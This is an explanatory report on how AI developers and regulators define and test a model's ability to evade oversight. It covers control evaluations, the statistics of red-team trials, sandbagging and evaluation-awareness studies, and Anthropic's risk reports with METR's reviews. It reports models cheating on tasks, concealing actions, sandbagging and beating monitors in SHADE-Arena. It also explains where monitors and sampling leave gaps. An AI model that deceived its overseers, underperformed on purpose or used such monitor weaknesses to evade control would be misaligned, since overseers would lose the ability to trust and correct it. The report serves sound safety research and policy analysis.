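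Each of OpenAI's tiers combines a level of stealth with a level of general ability, but a model might reach one without the other. It might be able to hide a flaw from expert reviewers and still lose track of a project that lasts several weeks. Its stealth would put it in Tier 2 and its general ability in Tier 1. OpenAI doesn't explain which should determine the tier. If Tier 2 requires both, a model could cross the threshold for subverting the company's real safeguards while officially in the lowest tier.

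Tier 2 is also hard to test for, because an ordinary evaluation may miss a model that can reliably avoid detection by many kinds of evaluation. OpenAI's general approach partly allows for this. It treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That resembles the burden of proof in Google's wording, but OpenAI describes it as an example of caution, not a fixed rule. Otherwise, OpenAI decides by weighing all the available evidence.

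None of the three tiers has its own list of consequences. OpenAI's general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further measures reduce that risk enough. The company calls the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. The framework mainly applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it also covers some internal models because of the risk that they will evade oversight.

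### Changes at OpenAI since August 2026

OpenAI announced that it would revise its approach in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the *Preparedness Framework*. It had already introduced new monitoring rules. OpenAI now monitors all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) where the model uses tools and is at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

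These rules assume that a model can be dangerous before anyone has decided to release it. OpenAI went further on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. The *Safety* section of OpenAI's news site listed no new version of either existing framework between 7 October and 9 November.

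Later in November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each capability threshold. The first threshold would prioritize monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing.

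Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but it describes only the model, so a threshold for monitorability would also have to include a test of the monitors.

### California and the European Union

The limit of 50 people or $1 billion in OpenAI's second framework comes from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, one of which is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Evasion therefore counts as a catastrophe only if it leads to harm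 on that scale.

The law also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. If the coding agent misled its monitor during ordinary work in a way that showed such an increase in risk, its developer would have to report it even if the deception caused no harm.

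This part of the law concerns what a model has done, whereas Google and OpenAI define their levels by what a model could do. An incident is easier to establish than an ability because investigators can examine records of what happened. But a model that has the ability and never uses it causes no incident.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four risks that every company following its safety chapter must assess, including loss of control. The code defines this as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and OpenAI's definition follows it closely. The code lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

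The code sets no minimum number of deaths for loss of control and assumes no particular safeguards. Each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable, and it may proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable by that standard. This lets companies adapt their tiers as models change, but two companies could follow the code and reach different conclusions about the same model.

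### Early warning or catastrophe

The table compares what each text assumes and requires.

| Text | Safeguards assumed | Harm named | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.0, Level 1 | Basic oversight | Significant loss of human control | No fixed consequence |
| Google, version 3.0, Level 2 | Monitoring of outputs and reasoning | Significant loss of human control | No fixed consequence |
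| Google, version 3.1, tracked level | Basic oversight | Significant but not severe harm | Periodic risk assessments, with more safeguards if necessary |
| OpenAI, Undermining Safeguards | Safeguards against other dangerous abilities | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards must withstand evasion if the model is High or Critical in another category |
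| OpenAI, Tiers 2 and 3 | Monitoring, including of reasoning | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | No deployment if the remaining risk is too high |
| SB 53, critical safety incident | The developer's actual controls and monitoring | Materially increased risk of catastrophe | A report to the state |
| EU Code | None specified | Loss of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Assessment, and no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable |

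Google's tracked level is the clearest early warning. Its definition assumes weak safeguards and specifies a limited harm, so a model should reach that level well before it could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's Tier 2 can also serve as a warning, but it comes later, when the model can already evade monitoring of its reasoning. The *Preparedness Framework* treats evasion mainly as something that makes other dangers worse.

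The EU Code comes closest to treating evasion as a catastrophe in itself, because it names the loss of control as the risk and does not require a further harm. OpenAI's Tier 3 describes a similar situation but focuses on the model. Most successful evasion would still fall short of what the Code describes, because people can still shut down a model that briefly avoids one monitor.

California's reporting rule also serves as an early warning, but it applies only after a model has deceived its developer. It also depends on the developer discovering the deception, so a fully successful attempt to subvert monitoring might never be reported.

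## How a red-team test turns the threshold into a measurement

To find out whether a model has crossed the subversion threshold, a developer has to estimate R, the chance that the model could cause serious harm despite its safeguards if it tried. The main tool is a *control evaluation*, a staged contest in which people make the model act as an adversary and count how often it succeeds. Converting that count into a percentage takes one line of algebra, but it is much harder to show that the percentage is close to R.

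### The contest

A *blue team* sets up the safeguards, and a *red team* controls the model and tries to cause harm despite them. In Balesni and colleagues' version, a judge decides whether each attack is fair and whether the harm is serious enough to undermine the case for safety. If an attack works, the blue team has to improve the safeguards before the next round. The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge will accept, and it can reopen once the model is in use. Nobody had tested this procedure extensively when Balesni and colleagues proposed it in 2024.

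To test a coding agent, the red team chooses a harmless action to stand in for real damage and has the agent attempt it in many different tasks. The agent may succeed, get caught by the safeguards, or fail without anyone noticing. The testers record all three outcomes, because an agent that fails unnoticed can try again.

Both teams work with a fixed amount of human review. People cannot check every action, so a monitor selects which ones they see. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 code changes a week at a company whose engineers have time to review 100. The engineers catch a harmful change only if the monitor ranks it among the 100 most suspicious and they then recognise it as harmful. If they had time to review 1,000, they would probably catch more with the same monitor. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also report how many actions people could review.

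The testers also measure how much useful work the agent does in separate runs where it works normally. Otherwise, the blue team could win by blocking everything. Shah and colleagues describe it as standard practice in control research to measure usefulness under ordinary conditions and safety under the assumption that the model is misaligned.

Making the model attack also avoids a weakness of behaviour tests. Balesni and colleagues point out that a scheming model might act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. In a behaviour test with 300 such opportunities, there would be about a 3% chance that it acted at all. In a control evaluation, the model attacks in all 300, so the testers learn what would happen on the rare occasion when a scheming model acted.

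### From a count to a verdict

Three hundred failed attacks do not prove that the next one will fail. If each attack has a chance q of succeeding and the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A developer needs about 300 clean trials to show that the success rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact number as 299. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 29,956.

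If one attack succeeds, the developer needs about 473 trials to support the same 1% limit. It also has to set the number of trials and the passing rule before it sees any results. If it kept adding trials after a success until the bound fell to 1%, the bound would no longer have 95% confidence.

The formula also depends on what counts as a trial. Kaur warns that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the result of the last, has run one trial, not a hundred. Red teams normally work this way, so they should develop their best attack first and then measure it on fresh tasks. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on that attack's success rate, but not on the success rate of a better attack that the red team never found.

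Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. If testers create tasks in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials falls by a factor of 1.9. Three hundred clean trials then count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. With families of 25, it would be about 3.4%.

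Finally, the bound applies to one attempt, whereas R covers a whole deployment, in which an agent may try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of leading to a shutdown (an invented figure), the developer would have to show that at most 0.3% of attempts succeed to keep the agent's overall chance below 1%. That takes about 1,000 trials with no successes. The developer could instead simulate an entire deployment in each trial, but running 300 of those would be expensive.

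### Slow harm and single acts

Some harms require many separate acts. An agent that wanted to delay a company's safety research by a year would have to do bad work again and again. If the safeguards have a chance p of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the safeguards have a 30% chance of catching each attempt (p = 0.3), they have a 97% chance of catching an agent that needs ten attempts, but only a 30% chance of catching one that needs a single attempt. Balesni and colleagues note that a short sequence of actions might be enough for a catastrophe, so an agent that needs only one attempt is a realistic concern.

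| Acts the harm requires | Chance of completing them uncaught if p = 0.3 | Value of p that cuts this chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | 49% | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 60% |
| 10 | 3% | 37% |

A mediocre monitor can therefore protect well against slow sabotage, but protecting against sabotage carried out in a single act requires a nearly perfect one. Shah and colleagues similarly write that limited human oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures that do significant damage.

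An audit that exposes slow sabotage after a week can still prevent most of the damage, but it comes too late if the agent has done something irreversible. For irreversible acts, only checks that can block the act beforehand should count towards p, and these are harder to provide. Shah and colleagues think that even a very confident alarm from an AI monitor should usually lead to an audit, not a shutdown, because a shutdown is costly and the monitor may be wrong. So p is likely to be lowest for irreversible harms, where a high p matters most. A developer should test the two kinds of harm separately, since a good average across both could hide a failure on irreversible acts.

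The formula is wrong when the attempts are correlated. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a monitor recognises a certain kind of sabotage. If it does, it catches every attempt; otherwise it catches none. Ten attempts then have the same 30% chance of detection as one, rather than the 97% calculated for independent attempts.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for an agent's successes. If two steps each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the agent should complete both 1% of the time. But if the same hidden condition determines the result of both steps, the agent completes both 10% of the time. Testers who measure the steps separately would not notice the difference, so they need at least some trials that run from beginning to end.

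Attempts can also influence one another. An agent that sees one attempt succeed may repeat the method, which lowers p for later attempts. People who have caught one attempt will probably look harder for the next, which raises p.

How much progress the agent loses when it fails also matters. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that has failed all ten test runs at each stage of a four-stage task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the same results cover only ten attempts. Wiping an agent's unfinished work after a failure can therefore keep a test result good enough for longer, even if the monitor does not improve.

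### Getting the model's best effort

More trials reduce statistical error, but they don't help if the model performed below its real ability. Testers might have given it poor tools or too little time, or never found the instructions that work best. Such poor elicitation makes R look too low and the model look safer than it is.

The usual remedy is to put more work into getting the model to perform well. Google tries to test its models with scaffolding and extra computing time, so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build with them. Balesni and colleagues recommend finding and correcting the model's mistakes over several rounds, and training it on correct examples where possible. This costs money, and methods improve so quickly that a thorough effort this year may look weak next year. Developers don't always go this far. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk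 Report* (2026) criticises the limited evidence Anthropic gathered about one model's ability to conceal its reasoning. Anthropic had not trained the model for the task.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, biases the result in the same direction and is harder to correct, because the model is working against the testers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect it. A red team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a password. A blue team then tried to identify which models were sandbagging. Using methods such as reading the models' answers and examining their internal activity, it judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. When it could also train the models, it got two right.

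Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. However, training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less for a control evaluation, because the testers mainly need to know what the model can do. But if training teaches the model something new, the test may overestimate the ability of the version that the company uses.

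Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with an artificial password may be easier to correct than one that underperforms for its own reasons. Their tests also had clear right answers, unlike a coding agent's open-ended work. Balesni and colleagues add that the training examples must come from someone or something at least as capable as the model. This condition is hard to meet in a control evaluation because the developer would need expert examples of how to defeat its own safeguards.

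Reinforcement learning doesn't need such examples, because it rewards the model for whatever works. But a model can learn only from actions it tries, and in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) researchers trained models that successfully resisted reinforcement learning by deliberately underperforming. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest using several methods and comparing the results. Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing a series of increasingly large models. If a larger model suddenly does worse on dangerous tasks, or stops improving, the developer should investigate. This comparison works only if the ability normally grows predictably with model size.

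### Making the test resemble real work

A model that can tell it is being evaluated can use that to decide when to sandbag. Apart from that, evaluation awareness is less of a problem in a control evaluation than in a behaviour test, because the red team has openly told or trained the model to attack. It can still distort the part of the test in which the agent works normally, and it could affect the safeguards if the monitor is a capable model that behaves differently when the harm is staged. Evaluation awareness usually makes a system look safer than it is, but it can also make it look less safe.

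The standard remedy is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares three measures of awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In simulated deployments, all three were within 2.6 times their level in real use, much closer than in traditional tests, but a model might still detect the remaining difference.

Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions being in a test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam mentioned tests about as often in safety evaluations as in normal use, except in one test of its resistance to manipulation by users. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. For this reason, Souly and colleagues also ask models directly to distinguish test data from real data, which measures whether they could recognise a test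 if they tried.

Even in a perfect simulation, a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test because of the work it is assigned. Souly and colleagues point out that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that companies probably don't yet give to models. As companies give models more of this work, the assignments will become less suspicious, but by then companies will need the results for models already doing it.

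An unrealistic task can also bias the result in either direction, even if the model doesn't notice that it is unrealistic. A harmful change may stand out more in a small, tidy project than in a company's real code, which makes the safeguards look better than they are. They look weaker than they are if the testers provide an opportunity that would never arise in practice. Larger and more varied sets of tasks, reviewed by outside experts, can reduce both errors, but Balesni and colleagues expect the gap between tests and real use to grow as models take on more complex work.

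Kaur found a large gap between benchmarks and real use, even for simple prompts. Prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, but it does illustrate why a success rate measured in one setting may not apply in another. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the term *transport assumption* for the belief that an agent will do no better in deployment than in the test, and note that this belief cannot be checked with the test itself.

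### When the red team is weaker than the model

If the model could devise a better attack than the red team found, the measured success rate is too low, no matter how many trials the testers run.

A defence can look strong only because nobody has yet attacked it well enough, as has happened in image recognition. Shah and colleagues describe how researchers presented a group of defences against manipulated images at a conference in 2018. Within a few months, a different team had fully defeated six of the seven it examined and partly defeated the other.

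Developers can compensate by giving the red team advantages. Its members can study the safeguards in detail, use search engines and weaker AI models, and learn from failed attempts. A real schemer would usually have fewer chances to learn, since a failed attempt may expose it. Balesni and colleagues also want to pay red teams partly according to the flaws they find and to include outsiders with no financial interest in a quick release. These advantages can make R look too high, so the developer may reject safeguards that would have worked, but that is usually better than accepting safeguards that would fail.

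None of this proves that the red team is stronger than the model. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that it is, and they doubt whether it will remain stronger than sufficiently capable systems. If it doesn't, a clean result becomes weak evidence when the developer most needs strong evidence.

Kaur suggests checking the test procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If the procedure exposes the ability in 90% of campaigns against such a model and gives a false alarm in 10% of campaigns against a harmless one, a single campaign that finds nothing reduces the odds that the tested model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If the false-alarm rate is 85% instead, the factor is only 1.5. AI companies often build suitable reference models but, according to Kaur, almost never publish the detection rate. Even a good rate would be misleading if the new model were better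 than the reference model at recognising tests.

### What a pass licenses

If the red team's best attack fails in all of 300 independent trials, a developer can be 95% confident that it succeeds in at most about 1% of attempts when this model carries it out against these safeguards in this job. To conclude that R is below 1%, the developer also has to argue that the model did its best, that the tasks were realistic, that the red team missed no better attack and that repeated attempts don't raise the risk above the limit. Those arguments rest on judgement, so Google combines testing with threat modelling and other information when it assesses its safeguards. Shah and colleagues consider stress tests generally better at finding weaknesses than at providing guarantees.

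A red-team result can go out of date even when the model, the safeguards and the job haven't visibly changed. Balesni and colleagues warn that human reviewers may become less attentive after a long period without incidents, and recommend regular staged attacks to keep them alert and measure any decline. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that a developer that discovers its model behaves differently in tests and in real use should narrow its safety claims to those the difference doesn't undermine.

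If a red-team test covers every route to serious harm, a pass limits the chance that a takeover will begin in that deployment. It doesn't measure the model's ability to take over, since the model may have passed only because the safeguards were strong. A failure doesn't show that the model could take over either, because the test ends once the harm has got past one company's safeguards, before anyone has tried to shut the model down or regain control. An agent that gets a harmful change past its reviewers in 5% of attempts may be unable to withstand those efforts.

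## Whether the models of 2026 could evade their overseers

Since October 2025, Anthropic has argued in a series of risk reports that its models would probably fail if they tried to sabotage the company unnoticed. It has become less sure of this as the models have improved, and in August 2026 it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

These ratings combine the chance that a model would attempt something harmful with the chance that it would succeed, so they are not estimates of R. A model that can evade its overseers could still get a good rating because it seems well behaved. Anthropic also means extreme harm, such as an act that makes a later global catastrophe at least 50% more likely. The evidence on the subversion threshold is in the narrower claims about what the models can hide.

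### The first argument, for Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) assessed the company's models as of summer 2025, mainly Claude Opus 4. It found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot was practice for a safety case that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models, and the team knew of no complete example from another developer. They called it a risk report because it describes the existing risk rather than showing that the risk is below a limit set in advance.

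Bowman and colleagues' case included three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than some tens of minutes. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when testers told it to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next. The first two claims concern the model's ability and the third its propensity. Bowman and colleagues didn't think these claims were enough on their own, so they also examined individual routes to harm.

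In the full report, Anthropic (2025) found this evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, but less so about harms that could result from a single action. Safeguards have only one chance to catch a single action, rather than the many they have during long sabotage.

An internal team and METR both reviewed the pilot. METR (2025) saw the unredacted text and other internal material, and interviewed key employees. Both reviewers agreed with the pilot's assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The exercise led Anthropic to change its training to make the models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

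### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, the inability argument had less to work with. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the company described a model that could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours, though not with full reliability. Anthropic still rated the risk "very low but not negligible" and gave four reasons:

1. Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
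2. Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use and outside tests, found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has a limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would find ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

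The second claim depends on the third, because a clean assessment means little if the model could have faked it.

Anthropic also relied on its experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. Customers had used it widely, including for important work, without any sign that it was pursuing goals of its own, and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument works only when the older model is similar and not much less capable. A model might also decide that it must not get caught, and then do nothing noticeable for many months, but Anthropic thought this very unlikely unless clumsier failures appeared first.

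Anthropic's researchers had deliberately trained models to be misaligned, but the models misbehaved inconsistently or readily confessed when questioned. One model hid its objective only after intensive extra training. These results suggest that a small mistake in training is unlikely to produce a model that schemes subtly, though most of the experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covered all the company's models, including those used only internally, and also assessed dangers other than sabotage, such as biological weapons. On sabotage, it repeated the four claims and the rating.

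### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with the second and fourth claims and mostly agreed with the first. It rated the third claim, that the model could not hide dangerous goals from the assessment, as "Uncertain".

One reason was evaluation awareness. Anthropic had generated fresh test scenarios in each run, but METR expected the model to recognise that they were artificial. Unless Anthropic studied how often this happened and how it changed the model's behaviour, good results in those scenarios would not be very informative.

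METR also gave several examples of mildly misaligned behaviour by Opus 4.6 that the assessment had missed, including cheating in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks. Cheating on a task is much less serious than scheming, but an assessment that misses it may also miss more serious misbehaviour.

The evidence about ability was also weak. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. However, five of them had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In a separate review, METR explained that Anthropic used a survey because most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models.

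METR's own preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 and other recent models might sometimes competently evade monitoring when they worked without written reasoning, and METR expected the same of Opus 4.6. These results don't contradict the fourth claim, which concerns ambitious harm under all of Anthropic's safeguards, but METR thought stronger tests of hidden reasoning were needed before anyone drew firm conclusions.

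It also found gaps in the safeguards. Anthropic automatically monitored only about 10% of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. A monitor that reads a random tenth of an agent's sessions will miss a single harmful session nine times out of ten, even if it recognises every harmful session it reads.

Anthropic revised its report in response, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's three significant objections to the third claim remained. METR was not fully independent in this review because Anthropic could veto its publication. METR wants to end that arrangement.

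METR was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. This is reasonable evidence, since millions of varied tasks can expose faults that laboratory tests miss. But it becomes available only after the developer has made the release decision it was supposed to inform. It also doesn't exist for models that stay inside the company, which may be the most capable and have the best opportunities for sabotage. And a record without incidents is less reassuring if the model is good at avoiding notice.

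### Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the model's risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, but also found it much more capable than earlier models, especially at software and hacking. It could therefore get around restrictions more easily, and Anthropic's staff were letting it work more autonomously.

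Some of the earlier arguments had become weaker. The gap in ability between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with older models. It was also less confident that its experiments with deliberately misaligned models applied to a model this capable. Mythos Preview had access to most of the actions that Anthropic was worried about, so Anthropic could not rely on limited access alone.

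Anthropic now divided the risk into whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It described its sources of evidence as often independent of one another, but tests of *covert capabilities*, the abilities a model would need to undermine oversight, supported its conclusions on both parts. If those tests missed something, Anthropic would overestimate both how well behaved the model was and how well the safeguards worked.

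Anthropic also relied on earlier risk reports, which had argued that models' covert capabilities were limited. It therefore thought that models up to the level of Opus 4.6 could not have hidden dangerous goals for long. METR had been uncertain about that point a few weeks earlier.

Mythos Preview was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete a difficult task, and in rare cases earlier versions had concealed what they were doing. Anthropic found no sign of a wider goal behind this behaviour and didn't think it implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models.

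### The first claim of the August report

Anthropic's August report covered models up to 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or carry out misaligned actions without leaving evidence that Anthropic's tests and monitors would pick up. The claim isn't directly about how much harm the models will do, but most of the later claims depend on it.

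Those claims deal with three kinds of misalignment: faults that Anthropic has already seen, severe unseen faults that would affect the model's behaviour in many situations, and severe unseen faults that only particular inputs would trigger. For each kind, Anthropic considers how much harm to expect and whether its safeguards would prevent it.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's reasoning | Why it needs the first claim |
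|---|---|---|
| Already seen | The observed cases are not catastrophic, and none suggests covert misalignment | A model good at hiding might reveal only its milder faults |
| Severe, widespread and unseen | Similar, less capable models would have shown it, and they did not | They would have shown it only if they could not hide it |
| Severe, limited to particular inputs and unseen | The same, but with less confidence because such faults appear less often | Hiding makes a rare fault even harder to find |

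The argument about safeguards has four steps. A model that wanted to cause harm would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then respond. The third step depends on the model lacking strong covert capabilities, because a model that had them might make every attempt look ordinary. Such a model might also choose its opportunities so well that it needs only one attempt, which would undermine the first step.

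A clean record is stronger evidence that a model is not severely misaligned if the developer would probably have noticed such misalignment. In an example with invented numbers, a developer thinks, before looking at a model's record, that there is a 10% chance it is severely misaligned. If the developer would notice this 95% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the developer would notice it only half the time, the chance falls to about 5.3%.

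Suppose a misaligned model makes one harmful attempt, and the safeguards catch it with the same probability. The overall chance of harm is about 0.03% if that probability is 95%, and about 2.6% if it is 50%. The developer is ten times as likely to miss misconduct at 50%, but the risk is almost a hundred times as high because the developer can miss misconduct twice, first when judging the model's record and again when trying to stop the attempt.

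The developer may also be wrong about how well it can detect misconduct. If it is 90% sure that it would catch misconduct 95% of the time, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would never catch any, the risk is about 1.1%, and about 98% of that comes from the second possibility. More months of clean records would do little to reduce this part of the risk, because a developer that could not catch misconduct would see clean records whether or not the model misbehaved. The developer should therefore focus on testing what the model can hide.

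Anthropic's case doesn't rest entirely on the first claim. For severe faults that appear only with particular inputs, it also argues that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough. It gives separate reasons for thinking that it has identified the main routes to harm and that nobody is likely to have planted misalignment on purpose. But these arguments are fairly informal, and the one about severe faults is another inability argument.

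### Why the rating rose

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In its September report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The incidents had made Anthropic's existing evidence less reliable, so the new rating doesn't mean that Anthropic had measured a sharp rise in its models' ability to evade oversight.

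Anthropic had reasoned that severe misalignment would be easy to spot because the models it had deliberately misaligned were not subtle. It became less confident of this after agents from another company broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. When Anthropic published the report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident that occurred while the UK institute was testing Mythos 5.

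Anthropic also disclosed its own mistakes. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, these included leaving agents with access to sensitive resources unmonitored in one case, and exposing models' written reasoning to grading during training. The first mistake weakens the claim that harmful attempts would happen under monitoring. The second matters because a model rewarded for writing acceptable reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it plans to do.

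Anthropic gives no numbers for "low" or "very low", so it is hard to tell how large the change was. In June, it had called the alignment risk "low" in the summary of its report on Mythos 5 and "very low" in the main text. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" later that month. The change in its claims about evasion is easier to follow.

| Report | Main models | Risk rating | Claim about evasion |
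|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, not completely negligible | Cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the assessment |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before | Not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence |
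| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |

The claims in the table are about slightly different abilities, so they don't show a steady decline on a single scale. A model that is "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" could also have moderate ones, which may be enough for a single harmful act.

By the time of Model 2, the models had also become hard to measure. Axios quoted Anthropic as being less confident in one assessment of Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The quotation appears to concern automated research rather than evasion. But the pilot's inability argument started from Opus 4's limits on long tasks, and tests that no longer register improvements can't support that kind of argument.

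### The abilities evasion requires

A model needs several abilities at once to evade good safeguards for long. Two of them, situational awareness and stealth, define Google's tracked level. The model also needs opaque reasoning, so it can plan without leaving a readable trace, and it must keep its aims secret when people question it or examine its work. In the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic also considered whether the model could act carefully and decisively, since a model that hesitates or makes careless mistakes may waste a good opportunity.

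A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a harm by showing that it lacks just one of these abilities, provided that the harm requires it. For example, a coding agent that hides a flaw perfectly but describes the plan in its notes will get caught if anyone reads them.

Keeping a secret is especially hard for a widely used model because it has so many conversations. If each of 100,000 conversations had an independent one in 10,000 chance of revealing the model's aims (both numbers are invented), at least one would almost certainly reveal them. This is probably the best argument for Anthropic's first claim as it applies to widespread misalignment. The argument is much weaker for a model that turns harmful only in rare situations, since most of its conversations would contain no secret to reveal.

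The published results suggest that these abilities are limited but growing. Anthropic uses a test called SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a harmful side task along with its ordinary work without alerting a monitor. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of notes on the company's evaluations, reports that when models could reason at length, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Sonnet 4.6. The models performed about equally well when they reasoned only briefly or when the monitor couldn't read their reasoning, so Mythos Preview's lead depends on the test conditions.

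A success rate of 5% would be far too high for a developer with a limit of 1%, but it isn't an estimate of R. The model had to get past one monitor, not a company's full set of safeguards, and the side tasks were stand-ins for harm. METR expected that further training would have raised Opus 4.6's score, but Anthropic told it that the experiments on that model had methodological problems and had probably overstated its performance. Some of the other 95% of attempts may also have failed without the monitor noticing.

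Anthropic also tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough that testers would never see it, but often enough that it would happen at least once in a larger deployment. The model did badly, but Anthropic put little trust in the result because it thought it had failed to draw out the model's full ability. This uncertainty matters because a model that can misbehave this rarely could have a misleadingly clean record in testing.

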